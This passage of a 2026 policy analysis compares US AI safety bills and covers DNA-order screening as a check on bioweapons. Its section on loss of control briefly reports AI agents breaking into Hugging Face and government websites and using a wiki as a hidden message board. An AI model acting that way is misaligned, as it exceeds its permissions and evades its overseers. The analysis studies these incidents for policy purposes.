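The secretary could, however, restrict particular users, purposes or means of access. For the medical model, a sensible order would stop unvetted users from getting help with dangerous laboratory work but would not restrict hospitals. The secretary would also have discretion not to act, and could weigh the benefits when deciding.

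The bill's procedures are much more demanding than those behind Commerce's June letter to Anthropic. A provisional order expires after 45 days at most, and the developer can ask for a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order. A final order needs written findings and expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes new findings. Courts can review final orders, but they can review provisional orders only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately could bring ten years in prison.

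These powers would also be the only lawful way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but only when the government cites that risk as its reason. In June, Commerce instead cited possible use by foreign military intelligence.

An emergency order would automatically cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its answers. It would bind only the developer, related companies and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it would do little about people independently running open weights they had already downloaded.

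### The revised bill and its rivals

The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes this clause targeted. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock had called the June draft the best federal safety framework so far but thought its sweeping limits on state laws made it harmful overall.

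Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not signed on. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two other proposals from the same week, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

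Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, officials must find a reason to stop a model, so it would stay on sale if weapons tests were inconclusive, as the 2025 laboratory trial was. Under the MONITOR Act, the same result could keep the model off the market, because the developer must wait until officials are satisfied.

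The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

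The draft would also let CAISI limit the pace of AI development by requiring companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require them to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest of the three, but its biggest weakness is delay. The secretary's power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

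The Future of Life Institute published its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December. Hamza Chaudhry's summary of the act lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control as threats. The act would require independent safety tests before developers used or deployed such systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic's draft is narrower. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence. The companies they evaluated could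 pay them if the fee did not depend on the result.

Anthropic's draft bill, as Politico described it, drops chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the research has been on biological weapons, which remain, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons. The government would also have to prove the risk to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), whereas Commerce needed no court's permission for its June letter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". The company has an obvious interest in how hard it is to block its own models, but requiring an independent judge to confirm the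 danger is a reasonable safeguard against political misuse.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. They had not published any text as of September, but Senate aides said it would require products to be designed to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz said the talks were about biological or nuclear threats.

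| Proposal | Main power over models | Role of CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Outside verification, emergency orders | One of several triggers |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Mainly a justification; the licence applies to advanced models generally |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testing and standards, limits on pace | Mainly a justification; the limits on pace need no weapons finding |
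| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent tests, bans | Chemical and biological weapons are one of three named dangers |
| Anthropic's draft | Court-approved blocking | Biological weapons only, as one of three triggers |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Duty of care, power to block | The main justification, in Cruz's account |

### From weapons to rogue agents

The Biden order already listed both cyberattacks and loss of control in 2023, as did SB 53 in 2025. The senators' 2024 framework listed cyberattacks but not loss of control. Until 2026, though, politicians mostly cited weapons when arguing for AI rules.

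Cyberattacks became a leading argument in the debate over AI regulation in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate afterward, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. The June dispute over Anthropic's models was also about cyberattacks.

Loss of control became a prominent concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, according to Lau and colleagues, companies disclosed further cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests. That month, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act,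 supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

This history explains why Chaudhry's summary begins with cyberattacks, although he had co-written the institute's 2024 paper on chemical and biological weapons. It also explains why the SAFE AI Act limits the pace of capability growth. Slowing that growth makes sense if the fear is that people will lose control of AI systems. If the only concern were weapons misuse, filters and vetted access would address it more directly.

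### The dispute over the wider scope

Supporters of the wider scope cite past events. In a letter of 16 September published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts and asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies. The signatories argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. This is good evidence for covering cyberattacks and loss of control, but the evidence on weapons consists of trials, forecasts and suspicious research, and includes no known attack.

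Separate laws would also duplicate much of the examiners' work, because checking a company's tests for weapons assistance requires access to the same unreleased models and internal records as investigating a runaway AI agent.

Critics object to the cost and the intrusion. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data sharing could expose trade secrets and private records. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

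Some supporters of regulation accept the harder objection, that the key terms have no agreed tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says the field has no "common measuring stick" for when a model becomes dangerous. It proposes that, within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and pathogen laboratories. Six months is optimistic for biology, where a single laboratory trial took more than a year.

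Loss of control is probably even harder to assess than weapons risk, for which researchers at least know how to run a controlled trial, even if the results so far have been imprecise. The July FRONTIER bill would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but it doesn't define the term, nor does it define "meaningful human oversight" or "cyber weapon". When OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, one engineer might have called it a loss of control and another a badly designed test. Under the bill, that judgment would determine whether the company had to report it.

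The SAFE AI Act has a similar problem. To limit the growth of capabilities, CAISI would need a way to measure them that companies could not easily manipulate. It could limit inputs such as computation instead, but that would have the same weaknesses as a compute threshold.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules will always lag behind the technology, and that competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" can adapt faster. Under the July bill, verifiers would be held accountable mainly by the threat of losing their licence, because they could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct. A verifier might also attract customers by being lenient, although the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry.

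For weapons tests in particular, the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators look like the better choice, because private verifiers would often lack the clearances needed to judge answers about nuclear weapons. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues more broadly that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. The institute warns, however, that a requirement to test before release depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. An understaffed office would have to approve models without adequate testing or delay them for reasons unrelated to their danger.

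Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

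## Screening DNA orders instead of models

Congress is also considering bills against biological weapons that would regulate companies that make DNA to order, rather than AI developers. A genetic design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. Many laboratories do that by sending the sequence to a supplier, which can check the order before filling it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that researchers still regard this step as the main chokepoint for stopping misuse.

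### How suppliers check an order

An order is a string of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or RNA. The supplier's software compares the string with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. If either check raises doubts, an employee reviews the order and decides whether to fill it, ask for more information, or refuse and report it.

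Human review matters because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match alone does not show danger. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes an early disagreement over such review. US guidance from 2010 suggested classifying each order automatically by its closest database match, while members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had a person review all the matches.

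A DNA supplier usually knows more about a customer's purpose than an AI developer knows about a user's. The supplier has the exact sequence, a name, a delivery address and often an institution it can contact, while the developer may have only a typed question. Screening is therefore closer than capability-based AI rules to the purpose tests in the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

Benchtop synthesisers complicate screening because they let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from anyone. Either the manufacturer has to vet the buyer, or the machine has to check each job.

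### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

Screening was voluntary at first. Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and private companies developed the first screening software a few years later (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. The US health department issued guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, but neither version was binding.

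The Biden order that set the compute thresholds also led to a stricter approach to screening DNA orders. Under the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), federal agencies would require the scientists they funded to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework's screening practices. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 letters. From October 2026, they would lower the minimum to 50 letters and also look for short pieces that someone could assemble into a dangerous sequence.

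President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which left the framework's standing in doubt, although funding agencies had already adopted the requirement. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also wanted to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for about a quarter of US work on human pathogens. NTI noted that the administration judged voluntary measures insufficient in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

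The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 letters or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory;
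- verify their customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, except during limited offline use. NIST will also test suppliers and their software by trying to get dangerous sequences past them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers had largely vouched for themselves.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Losing funding could cost a large university far more than the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53.

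The policy does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, includes comments from three specialists. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who supported SB 1047, welcomed the policy but hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, and that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part. A future president could also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with the 2024 framework.

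### The bills before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would extend screening to private buyers. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including foreign companies. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and a court could order a company that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000.

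The bill would also create a system for suppliers to report doubtful orders without exposing their customers' secrets. Esvelt worries that someone could divide an order among several companies so that each saw only part of it. A shared system could put the parts together. To limit the burden on legitimate research, suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities with a good record, and the rules would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

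A related House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since it was introduced on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In July the U.S. House of Representatives passed a more modest measure, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that this bill directs NIST to develop technical standards. Standards would make screening more accurate, but private suppliers would still need a legal duty or a commercial reason to use them.

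In June 2026, life scientists, security specialists and the heads of leading AI companies asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. HealSecurity, a website that reposted their letter, calls it a rare point of agreement between AI's builders and its sceptics. Williams (2026) reports in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the appeal. Williams also writes that the Cotton and Klobuchar bill would make suppliers keep records, but the text introduced in January does not require this. The Commerce Department would have to add the requirement in its rules, or Congress would have to amend the bill.

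AI companies can easily support this proposal because its costs fall on the DNA industry, so that industry's support is more telling. NTI reports that major US suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, since companies that already screen orders must compete with others that save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could protect large suppliers from competition.

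### What is binding now

California acted before Congress. Governor Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). The May version of the bill barred suppliers and manufacturers from selling in the state unless they followed the federal framework as revised in September 2024. The California State Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026), an analysis of that version, says that no later revision or successor would count. If the final law kept this clause, it ties suppliers to a text that the federal government replaced five weeks later. Using a fixed text protects the state if federal policy weakens, but it also means that the state won't automatically benefit from improvements.

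Mehta and Hopkins compare the American rules with those in Britain and the European Union. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to check both sequences and customers. The European Commission proposed a mandatory system in December 2025, with audits by member states. The proposal's maximum fine would be a larger share of a company's revenue than the 3% that the AI Act allows for developers of general-purpose models.

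| | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Issued; in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, then up to five years' ineligibility |
| California AB 1864 | Signed; probably in force from January 2027 | Suppliers and machine manufacturers doing business in the state | $1,000 in the May version |
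| Cotton and Klobuchar bill | Not passed | Everyone selling to US customers | $750,000 for a company |
| UK guidance | Published | Nobody; voluntary | None |
| EU proposal | Adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | 5% of annual global revenue |

A private buyer in the United States, Britain or the EU can therefore still find suppliers with no general legal duty to screen orders. Other laws, such as US export controls and the rules on especially dangerous pathogens, restrict certain sequences but do not set up a general system for checking orders.

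### When AI changes the sequence

Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so a design that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence might pass. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) recounts a 2025 study in *Science* in which Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used freely available protein-design software to produce variants that existing screening tools did not reliably catch. The tools were then patched but still missed about 3% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work. The study took place on computers, so it did not establish how many of the variants would have been harmful.

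The patch fixed a weakness researchers had found, but newer design software may create others. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a virus not seen in nature, according to Bettelheim and Owens. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms.

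The Cotton and Klobuchar bill still relies on such a list, although it would let officials add sequences quickly and would fund research on predicting what a sequence does. Software that could reliably predict this would screen orders better than any list, but it could also help someone design a pathogen.

Customer checks can still help when a supplier cannot recognise a new toxin, because the supplier may notice that the buyer has no laboratory or that the stated project makes no sense. These checks therefore matter more as AI gets better at designing such toxins. Anthropic similarly concluded that its filters could not reliably judge an expert's intent.

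### A few suppliers can weaken the system

Screening works only if most suppliers do it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The true share is probably higher, because some may screen without advertising it. China has no national screening policy, but its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the industry consortium and say that they screen.

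American law could considerably influence DNA screening abroad. US customers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Their estimate assumes that foreign suppliers who adopt screening for American customers also use it for others.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen and 90% of those catch a particular order. The chance that a randomly chosen supplier stops it is then

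0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

Someone who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that filled the order (1 − 0.72³) and a 98% chance of being flagged by at least one (1 − 0.28³). An attacker can keep trying if suppliers only refuse doubtful orders, whereas reporting the first refusal can start an investigation. The duty to report in the November policy may therefore matter as much as the duty to screen.

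Real attackers would not choose at random if they knew which companies were careless. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public information to leave some doubt about which suppliers might let an order through. The state AI laws take the opposite approach and rely on companies publishing how their safeguards work.

### How much screening can replace AI rules

Screening DNA orders avoids several problems of weapons-based AI rules. It does not require a compute threshold or a measure of uplift, and it works the same way whether a customer got help from Claude, an open-weight Chinese model or a library book. It also doesn't restrict the use of AI for other purposes. Finally, it makes materials harder to get, and the 2025 laboratory trial left out the step of getting them.

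Even within biology, screening covers only some routes to a weapon. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. She calls screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

Screening is weakest against governments. A state laboratory can buy its own DNA synthesizers, use a domestic supplier or give a plausible scientific reason for an order. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases planned work at a military research institute, which might pass an ordinary customer check.

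### Chemicals and nuclear material

Governments also control the materials for other CBRN weapons, but they cannot simply copy DNA screening. A DNA sequence contains specific information about what it encodes, whereas regulators can tell almost nothing about a buyer's purpose from an industrial chemical alone. Chemical controls therefore depend on the type and quantity of the chemical, the buyer's stated use and the destination, and are backed by export licences and OPCW inspections.

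These checks work best for precursors with few civilian uses, because each sale is unusual enough to investigate. For a common chemical such as chlorine, checking every sale would produce mostly false alarms.

Fissile material is scarce enough that inspectors can measure it and compare the total with a state's records, so a missing quantity is a warning. Counting is much less useful in biology because a laboratory can copy a small DNA sample many times.

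AI rules therefore add least to the existing controls on nuclear weapons. They should add more against crude chemical attacks, although the state laws' "expert-level" wording might not cover them.

### Nine layers of defence

An August 2026 RAND study led by Steph Guerra proposed combining controls on information and materials. It covers only biological attacks about ten times as severe as COVID-19 or worse, and focuses on preventing them. According to Axios, its nine measures would limit access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. Guerra told Axios that AI in biology was advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

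RAND divides possible attackers into six types, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose science nearly matches America's. According to ScholarPeer, RAND finds a trade-off between blocking attackers and deterring them. Governments may stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but threats of punishment do little to deter someone driven by ideology. A state programme can get around most obstacles but has more to lose from retaliation.

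An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose novices make 90 of 100 attempts and experts make ten. Each of three safeguards stops 90% of the novices who reach it but only 10% of the experts. On average, one safeguard alone would stop 82 of the 100 attempts. If you assumed that each safeguard stopped the same 82% of whatever reached it, you would expect fewer than one attempt to get past all three:

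100 × 0.18³ ≈ 0.6

The correct calculation treats the two groups separately:

90 × 0.1³ + 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.4

About twelve times as many attempts succeed as the first calculation suggests, and experts make nearly all of the successful ones. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely help, but a safeguard that works on different attackers, such as deterrence against states, would do more.

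The hardest measures in RAND's plan would take more than four years to put in place, and several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers not only prevention but also detecting outbreaks, identifying attackers and responding to an attack.

RAND also suggests pooling warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. A few odd questions to a chatbot or one unusual DNA order means little alone, but the two together might justify an investigation. Connecting them would require AI companies to keep records of customers' questions and share some of those records, which would affect the privacy of many people who have nothing to do with weapons.

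## Do these rules end up regulating AI as a whole?

Screening restricts only synthetic DNA, whereas AI rules meant to prevent weapons assistance apply to models that also write software and summarise contracts. Critics therefore argue that these rules end up regulating AI in general. The table compares the main rules and proposals, including some that never took effect.

| | Models covered | Weapons clause | Baseline | Harm threshold | Power over the model |
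|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden order (2023, revoked 2025) | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | None stated | None | Reports to the government |
| Senators' bill (2024, lapsed) | Over 10^26, if general-purpose or built for sensitive fields | "Outputs that pose" CBRN or cyber risks | What people could do without any covered model | None | Review of up to 90 days; power to prohibit release |
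| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Over 10^26 and $100 million | Creating or using a CBRN weapon | Information ordinary people could find without a covered model | "Mass casualties", no number | Reasonable care before release; ability to shut down |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 10^26 | "Expert-level assistance" | Sources other than foundation models | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Published safety framework; yearly audit in Illinois |
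| EU AI Act and code | Over 10^25, or designated | Significantly lowering barriers or increasing harm | The web and competing models | No fixed number | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic (June 2026, lifted) | Two named models | None; it cited military intelligence | None | None | Licence for all foreign access |
| Executive order of June 2026 | The most capable models | Not published | Not published | Not published | Voluntary government access before release |
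| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Over 10^26 | "Assistance that is not publicly available" | Public information; unclear for other chatbots | Same as the state laws | Outside verification; emergency suspension |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | Their own models | Significant help to people with little training | AI of 2023 (Anthropic, novel weapons); tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | Catastrophe; thousands of casualties for OpenAI | Filters, vetted access, possible delay |

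Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives New York's casualty threshold as 100, but the amended statute says more than 50.

The column on models supports the critics, because most of the government rules select models by size or general ability, without first requiring evidence that a particular model can help with weapons. The column on powers supports them much less, because the powers range from requiring paperwork to taking a product off the market.

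The critics' argument has four steps:

1. The skills that help someone make a weapon are the same skills that help with ordinary science.
2. A rule aimed at those skills must therefore cover the whole model.
3. Duties on the whole model affect everything people use it for.
4. Narrower rules, on harmful uses or on materials, would prevent as much harm.

### Weapons skills and ordinary science

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, observe that a model's detailed knowledge of virology could help someone make a weapon or speed up vaccine research, depending on who is using it and why. Help with a failed experiment could also serve either purpose.

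The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) criticized the term "dual-use" in its comments on draft guidance about the misuse of foundation models, which the standards laboratory NIST published in 2024. ICLE wrote that almost any tool has good and bad uses, so the term is "nearly meaningless as a basis for targeted regulation". It also thought the label implied that a model was harmful until someone showed otherwise.

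ICLE is right about the word, but the Biden order's definition also required a model to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk. The objection is stronger against NIST's list of example risks, which ranged from CBRN weapons to deception and sexual images of children and may not have been complete. ICLE noted that some people would call political parody deceptive, and warned that wording about models that evade human control could cover much automated software. Weapons are the most clearly defined item on such a list, so the objection gets stronger as legislators add other dangers.

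How far the skills can be separated also depends on the weapon. Anthropic could separate them more easily for nuclear weapons than for biology, so the first step of the critics' argument is roughly right for biology and chemistry but mostly wrong for nuclear weapon design.

### From the skill to the whole model

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why rules for general models tend to rely on size and computation. Tools that screen job applicants, tenants and borrowers all help someone make a decision, so a legislature can write common rules on fairness and explanation. A chatbot that writes children's stories, drafts legal documents and repairs software has no such common purpose, and its uses share only technical features. The paper describes rules built on those features as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

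Technical definitions also make rules easier to evade. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The new crops had similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks, but fell outside the rules. An AI developer could similarly stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay below a threshold of 10^26.

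Their example of over-inclusion is a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computation. The Biden order's interim reporting duties would have covered it, because they applied to any model above the computation threshold. The state laws and the EU's Act would not, because they cover only models with general abilities.

A law can cover a whole model without restricting all of its uses. It can use the model to determine who has duties and still require only a narrow remedy, such as the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 or the limits on particular users that the FRONTIER Act would allow. The critics' second step is therefore mostly right about which models a rule covers, but it does not show how much of a model's use the rule will limit.

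### Publication, licensing and withdrawal

Someone who uses a chatbot to do accounts will not notice that its developer has published a safety framework. A licensing requirement does affect that person, because the whole model has to wait for approval, and so does a withdrawal. When Fable 5 was withdrawn, its customers lost access for 19 days in June 2026, whatever they used it for.

Invented figures show how far apart these remedies are. Suppose that ten million people use a model each day, 2% of them ask about biology or chemistry, and a weapons filter wrongly refuses 5% of that group:

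10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10,000 people affected each day

A 19-day withdrawal would deprive users of 190 million days of use. The filter would need 19,000 days, or about 52 years, to affect as many. The comparison may understate the filter's harm, because a vaccine researcher could lose more from a refusal than an accountant loses from a day without a chatbot. Still, the gap is so large that it makes little sense to call both remedies "regulating AI as a whole".

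The state laws are among the lighter rules. They regulate AI as a whole only in the sense that accounting rules regulate everything a company sells. The EU's AI Act goes further because the Commission can withdraw a model from the market, though it has not yet done so.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

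Commerce's letter to Anthropic, sent the following month, has all three. California's law has the first two, but a legislature passed it. Severity needs to be judged separately, though, because a rule with more of these features can be milder than one with fewer. The Biden order also had all three but required only reports from AI developers, while the MONITOR Act would have only two and would require approval for every advanced model. Kapoor and Narayanan seem to accept that severity matters separately, since they rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest.

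They worry more about where such measures lead. Open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, they argue, so a government serious about keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to capable models, which would take a licensing system. They challenge supporters to say where they would stop, and whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. Later technologies would prompt the same demands, and a response to one danger could become a permanent power over what people may build and publish.

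Events since May partly support the view that these rules lead to regulating AI as a whole. The Commerce Department briefly imposed a licence requirement, one senator proposed licensing, and a House draft would limit the pace of AI development. But these steps responded mainly to cyberattacks and runaway AI agents, and several measures that were based on weapons risks have been narrowed or withdrawn. California passed a disclosure law instead of SB 1047, New York dropped its ban on certain releases, and the Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule before most of it applied.

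The history that Kapoor and Narayanan cite is mixed too. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also retreated from its controls on encryption. But terrorism with dynamite helped bring about an expansion of FBI surveillance that the country accepted. Rules can therefore grow as Kapoor and Narayanan fear, but legislatures and courts have often cut them back.

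### Regulating uses and materials instead

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made a wider argument about "nonproliferation" in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By nonproliferation they mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open weights. They expect these policies to fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. Criminals can also ignore a licensing rule.

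They think the attempt would also do harm. A policy that relies on a few companies to contain dangerous abilities can fail after one leak or theft. If many products depend on the same model, one flaw affects them all. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models. In their view, this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk, just as the information on websites doesn't make it an internet risk. Controls on dangerous materials and equipment work against attackers whether or not they use AI. They would invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For biology, their 2026 essay suggests better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look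 for gaps in these defences.

This argument is persuasive about what governments should fund, but much of the alternative to regulating models does not exist yet. The new American policy on DNA screening came 15 months late and does not cover buyers without federal money. Kapoor and Narayanan explain the delay well, pointing out that resilience needs many agencies and legislatures to cooperate, whereas the executive can restrict an AI company by itself. Until they cooperate, the prospect of better controls on materials is a weak reason to do without rules on models.

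Although they are prominent critics, their position is also fairly close to the state laws. In 2025 they listed transparency duties for developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protections among measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be. In 2026 they named auditing as another point of agreement with people who consider AI abnormal. The California and Illinois laws consist largely of such measures. The two critics oppose licences and limits on release.

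They also object in principle that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are open to this objection because forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model to work from. The FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against catastrophe has the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues would regulate what people do with AI. Their approach suits hiring, where the employer who uses the tool is easy to find and already answers to discrimination law. It suits weapons less well, because the user is hiding. They do allow rules on the technology itself as a last resort, and mention biosecurity as a possible case, on three conditions:

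- rules on uses would be impractical;
- the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the benefits of regulating outweigh the harms.

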